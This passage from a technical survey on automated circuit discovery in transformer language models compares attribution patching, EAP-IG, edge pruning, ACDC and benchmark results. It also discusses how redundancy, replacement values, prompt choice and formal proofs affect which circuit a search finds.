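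In a real network the errors can be much larger. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching on the Python task and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). EAP's estimate of an edge's effect was typically about twice the true value. EAP also fails completely with the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patch, which makes every gradient zero. Researchers have to rank the edges with a different measure, such as the logit difference.

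Even so, EAP recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks. It can do this because it only needs to rank the edges roughly correctly. The manual circuits are too uncertain, though, to prove that EAP finds more accurate circuits than ACDC. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues got better results by running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept than by using EAP alone.

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues proposed a correction, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Suppose an output equals a when a is at most 1 and stays at 1 when a is larger. If a is 2 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, the gradient at the original input is 0, so EAP misses the edge. Between the two inputs, the gradient is 0 for half of the interval and 1 for the other half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the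 change in a, which is −2, gives the true effect of −1.

One version of EAP-IG moves the model's input gradually from one prompt to the other, usually in five steps. Another moves the internal activations instead, which takes a separate set of steps for each layer. Both require little enough compute to use on models with billions of parameters. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to study whether the models predict a living agent after phrases such as "The victim was examined by the". In Qwen 3 4B, 1.74% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the effect, while in the other models it took 7–13%. Random sets of edges of the same size recovered almost nothing.

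### Learning which edges to keep

EAP scores each edge as if all the others stayed intact, so it can undervalue edges that matter mainly in combination. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to avoid this by adjusting all the edges together. It gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the original signal and 0 replaces it. Training adjusts the masks to bring the pruned model's output close to the full model's while limiting how many edges remain. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters.

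Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combined the two approaches. They used EAP with a lenient threshold to discard the least promising edges, then ran Edge Pruning on the rest. In their test on the names task in GPT-2 small, each method removed about 94% of the edges:

| Method | Logit difference | Time on one Nvidia H100 |
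|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and kept all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP had dropped. These heads work by changing what the name movers attend to, so it makes sense that scoring edges separately would undervalue them. But EAP achieved most of the hybrid's result in 4 seconds, and Gu and colleagues tested only one task on one small model.

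### Narrowing or reusing the search

Accelerated path patching, the method in *APP*, combines two ways of pruning attention heads before the search. One scores a head by its weights and activations. The other scores it by the difference between its activations on the original and counterfactual inputs, so a head scores close to zero if it behaves the same on both. The method keeps heads that score high on either measure, because some heads matter to a task even though their activations hardly differ between the two inputs. It then runs path patching automatically.

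Across five tasks and four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, the pruning step removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure was 60–93% faster than path patching on the full model. The resulting circuits recovered about 70% of the logit difference on average, compared with roughly 75% for full path patching. On the names task in GPT-2 small, *APP* found 18 of the 21 heads that the full search selected and added one other. Its circuit recovered 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the full search, so missing a few heads can noticeably reduce recovery.

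All these methods start again for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single policy to prune the graph for many behaviours. EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 small's graph to 3,000 edges. The policy then removes up to 30 edges at a time, or all the remaining edges out of one component. It is rewarded for a smaller circuit and penalised if the circuit's output strays too far from the full model's. Training covered twelve behaviours, four variants each of the names, greater-than and Python tasks.

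Without further training, the policy found circuits for seven new behaviours, including subject-verb agreement and simple syllogisms. Most of them scored above 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no edges and 1 means a perfect match with the full model. Additional training on each behaviour improved the weaker results and made the circuits smaller. Khadka compared these circuits with ACDC's, aiming for a score of at least 0.9, and ACDC found a smaller circuit on nine of ten behaviours. For choosing between "he" and "she", ACDC's circuit had 67 edges and the policy's had 390. The exception was naming a country's capital, where ACDC never scored above 0.72.

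The policy uses about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC. But training it took around 600,000 runs, so on these figures it would have to find circuits for roughly a hundred behaviours before it saved any computation. The extra training on a new behaviour takes another 40,000 runs, more than ACDC needs to find a circuit from scratch. Khadka claims no overall saving and presents the result as evidence that a search procedure can carry over to new behaviours. The comparison shows that ACDC is still useful in 2026 for finding a small circuit in a small model.

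### Results on a common benchmark

Most of these studies chose their own tasks and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a shared benchmark with four models of up to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1% of the graph. The benchmark scores a circuit by its faithfulness, here defined as

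f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every edge carries its counterfactual value. A score of 1 matches the full model. Plotting f against circuit size then gives two overall measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

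Some of the CMD results from 2025 were:

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

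EAP-IG on inputs had the best average over all models and tasks. It is meant to approximate exact patching, yet exact patching did much worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They also point out that even the exact effect of one edge may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together. The learned mask accounts for many edges at once, but it did not come first either.

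Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported new entries on the benchmark's private test data. Hybrid-Ens had the best results on CPR. It averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a form of Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. It reached 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs, but its developers entered results only for the two smallest models. Another entry did especially well on CMD by changing how it selected edges after scoring them. It discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, controlled the share of edges with positive scores, and used an optimisation program to assemble the circuit. Its advantage over EAP-IG was usually 0.01 or less, and it did far worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14.

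A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits' scores averaged well over twice the full model's. Such circuits leave out components that lower the right answer's logit, so they perform the task better than the model does but describe the model less accurately. CMD is the more relevant measure for explaining the model.

No method leads on both measures. In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* introduced JuntaLearner, which patches sets of attention heads together. It learns which heads tend to appear in sets with large effects, and gradually shrinks the sets to separate the important heads from the rest. On the benchmark's public test data, JuntaLearner had a better CMD than the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another method from 2026, but a lower CPR. Both methods rank heads, so these results are little evidence of how they compare with the best methods for edges.

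*Slaying the Hydra* also criticises how both measures weight circuit size. Half of each score comes from circuits that contain more than half of the graph, and at that size nearly every method has already recovered the behaviour. A method that finds a good circuit with 1% of the edges gets little credit, although researchers usually want small circuits.

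## How redundancy, replacement values and prompts change the circuit

A circuit can match a model's behaviour closely and still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer in the names task. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads that now wrote the answer.

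Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads behaved much like the name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* later reported similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

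### Completeness and minimality

To look for missing parts, Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with the model under further damage. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for any set of heads in the circuit. The circuit is complete if

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every K, where C \ K is the circuit without the heads in K. Suppose a model has two identical pathways and needs only one of them to produce the answer. A circuit that contains just the first pathway is perfectly faithful. But if K is that pathway, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still answers correctly through the second one.

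A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But a search that added heads to K one at a time to widen the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

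Judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing a worse circuit. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within about 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the head-by-head search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

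Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing unnecessary. Removing a backup head from an intact circuit changes little, so the test for each head first ablates some other set of heads and then measures the effect of removing that head too. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different set for each head.

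### OR gates, majority votes and the direction of patching

Redundancy also misleads automated searches. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which an MLP combines the outputs of two heads, x and y, as

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If x and y can only be 0 or 1, this is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Suppose both are 1 on the original input, so the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. ACDC first replaces x with 0. The output is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so nothing has changed and ACDC deletes the edge. It then tests y with x still at 0. The output falls to 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so ACDC keeps this edge. The order of testing alone decides which input ends up in the circuit.

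Head importance scoring found neither input because both gradients are zero at x = y = 1, where a small change to either input leaves the ReLU at zero. EAP would miss both for the same reason. Integrated gradients would give each input a score of −0.5 if x and y fell from 1 to 0 together.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* describes a related case in which three components each output 1 and a later component takes the majority. Changing any one of the three has no effect, so each looks unimportant, but changing two reverses the result. ACDC would delete the first one it tests and keep the other two.

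Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the direction of patching determines which kind of gate a researcher can find. The researcher can instead start from the counterfactual input, where both inputs of the OR gate are 0, and restore one original value at a time. Restoring either x or y raises the output from 0 to 1, so this test finds both. An AND gate needs both inputs, so only the corrupting test finds them. Running both tests therefore covers both gates. In the majority vote, restoring one value out of three also has no effect, so the researcher has to patch components in pairs.

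Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the direction of patching also matters when testing a finished circuit. A researcher can run the original input and put counterfactual values everywhere outside the circuit, or run the counterfactual input and restore the original values inside it. Both tests measure how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. But in the second, the restored signal can also travel along connections outside the circuit, so some of the behaviour attributed to the circuit may depend on those connections.

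### Components that lower the right answer

Searches also tend to miss components such as the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer. If ACDC's objective is to keep the logit difference high, deleting a negative head looks like an improvement. Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which ACDC recovered these heads with this objective.

Deleting these heads changes the output, so ACDC should keep them when it uses KL divergence as its metric. But it recovered them only with a threshold so low that it kept 443 edges, including many from heads outside the manual circuit. Conmy and colleagues treat the additional heads as mistakes, though some could be real parts of the circuit that the manual trace missed.

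Another option is to keep the circuit's logit difference close to the model's, rather than as high as possible, but this proved unstable. When the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, the search discards components that help the right answer, although it would keep the same components if the difference were below the model's. In one run, the circuit's logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0, while the model's was about 3.5.

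### Replacement values and metrics

ACDC's agreement with known circuits depends heavily on the values that replace deleted signals and on the measure of error. Conmy and colleagues tested both, measuring agreement by the area under the ROC curve, as in their main comparison. The task metric is the logit difference for the names and Python tasks, and the probability difference for the greater-than task.

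| Task | Counterfactual values, KL divergence | Zeros, KL divergence | Counterfactual values, task metric | Zeros, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.447 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.461 | 0.491 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.929 |
| Compiled model, proportions | – | – | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled model, reversal | – | – | 0.200 | 1.000 |

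On the names task, either change brought ACDC's score close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The ranking of methods also changed. With counterfactual values and the logit difference, head importance scoring reached 0.836 and ACDC reached 0.589. Zeros may have given poor results because later components rely on an earlier component's average output, which zeros remove along with the information under study.

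The compiled models show the opposite pattern. These are tiny transformers whose weights come from a written program instead of training, so their true circuits should be known. One computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list. For both, ACDC found the reference circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros and did much worse when it used counterfactual values.

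Miller and colleagues traced this result to the reference circuits. In the proportions model, one edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge is unnecessary by that test, but replacing it with zero removes the positions and breaks the model. The reference circuit included the edge. The earlier scores were low because the reference circuits did not match the counterfactual replacements. When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits that did, ACDC and edge-level versions of both older methods recovered them perfectly.

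They then varied the test behind Wang and colleagues' figure of 87%. Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores, with a median well above 100%, even though this version best matches the circuit as its discoverers described it. Replacing activations with values from single counterfactual sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every word position, instead of only at chosen ones, also lowered the scores, and some combinations of settings produced scores below zero.

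The circuit's score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a recovery of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% for one prompt and 200% for the other, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score. The circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, where the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

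Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. They recommend testing a circuit at the level of detail at which its discoverers defined it, for example by ablating edges to test a claim about edges. They don't think there is one correct replacement value. Zeros suit a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Averages over similar sentences preserve that mechanism's effect, so the circuit covers only the choice between names. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation, and scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

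### One task, several circuits

The circuit also depends on the prompts, because most search methods average over them and return one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with prompts that require different mechanisms. They used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of edges in Llama 3.1 8B for addition and for recalling which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit from an equal mixture of the two prompt types scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes.

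The circuit combines two mechanisms, which can be seen from its edges but not from those last two scores. Of those edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

The same could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the grammar or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from related variants. A transfer counted as a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the estimated sampling noise. Over three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

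| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The box task accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs with no transfer their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret because one mechanism might include the other or the two might just overlap.

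*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion by changing the words but not the task. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again, and the model had to repeat the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixture of all four. Running ACDC on five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), with three samples of prompts for each of the five word conditions, produced 75 circuits.

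Circuits from different bands had different edges, but most of the variation came from repeating the search with new prompts. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges, and two from the same band shared only 39%. These differences hardly affected performance, and circuits did about as well on prompts from another sample of the same band as on prompts from their own sample.

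Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences between bands had a function by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges specific to one band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others. Edges that served only rare words, for example, should not have helped with common ones. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits again had different edges but transferred well.

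A method that never detects separate mechanisms would give the same results, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or look up a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

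Together, the two studies show that edge overlap is a poor guide to whether mechanisms differ. In the largest Pythia model, circuits with an overlap of 37% worked almost interchangeably, while Rai and colleagues' seven failed pairs had a higher median overlap, 45%. Testing whether a circuit still works on the other prompts gives better evidence. The studies' results on that test are compatible, because changing word frequency leaves the required computation the same, while adding a third person to a sentence or asking about a later box may change it.

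Transfer tests also have weaknesses. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rarer-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In Rai and colleagues' study, every circuit had the same share of the edges, so size can't explain the failures. But a fixed limit could force a search to drop parts of a mechanism that both variants use.

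It is also unclear how much of the variation in edges comes from the model and how much from the search. The model may have several routes to the right answer, or the search may choose nearly arbitrarily among edges with small effects. If there are several routes, they can't be entirely separate, because removing any one of the 75 circuits cut accuracy to below 0.5%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. They also recommend testing only the selected edges. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, as many studies do, raised the measured accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

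Rai and colleagues instead grouped the prompts by their EAP-IG scores before searching for a circuit in each group. This completely separated prompts for different tasks, and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs with no transfer. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers had also set the number of groups in advance, which they wouldn't know for an unfamiliar task.

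### Circuits with proofs

All these tests use a finite sample of inputs and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software that proves properties of a neural network over a continuous range of inputs. They joined each network to a copy of its circuit and had the software bound the difference between their outputs. This gives two kinds of guarantee:

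- **Inputs:** the circuit stays within a chosen tolerance of the network for every input in a small region around given examples, with the components outside the circuit fixed at constant values.
- **Patched values:** the circuit stays within the tolerance on the given examples, whatever values the outside components take from inputs in a chosen region.

They tested the method on small image classifiers. The circuits consisted of neurons for handwritten digits and of convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, for the other images. A search that checked only sampled inputs took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region:

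| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

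Circuits found with zeros or averages held for patched values in 33–63% of cases. The proved circuits always held and were about the same size, averaging 5 to 66 components. The slowest set took about 90 minutes per circuit. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current software can't handle state-of-the-art models, and they report no results for language models.

Researchers have also studied when a search can guarantee that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Testing components one at a time isn't always enough. Suppose three components output a, b and b, and the network combines them with exclusive or, in which two equal signals cancel, so the result is a. Removing any single component changes the result, but removing both copies of b does not. A search that tests one component at a time therefore keeps all three.

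This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined guarantee has this property when the region for patched values includes the region for inputs, and when every mixture of possible activations also counts as possible. A single pass like ACDC's then ends with a circuit from which no set of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. A smaller faithful circuit may still exist, so Hadad and colleagues use a slower algorithm to find a lower bound on the size.

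A minimal circuit can be incomplete. When y is 1 in the OR gate, the output stays at 1 for every value of x between 0 and 1. A circuit with only y would therefore be minimal and satisfy the guarantee for patched values, but it would omit x, which the network also uses.
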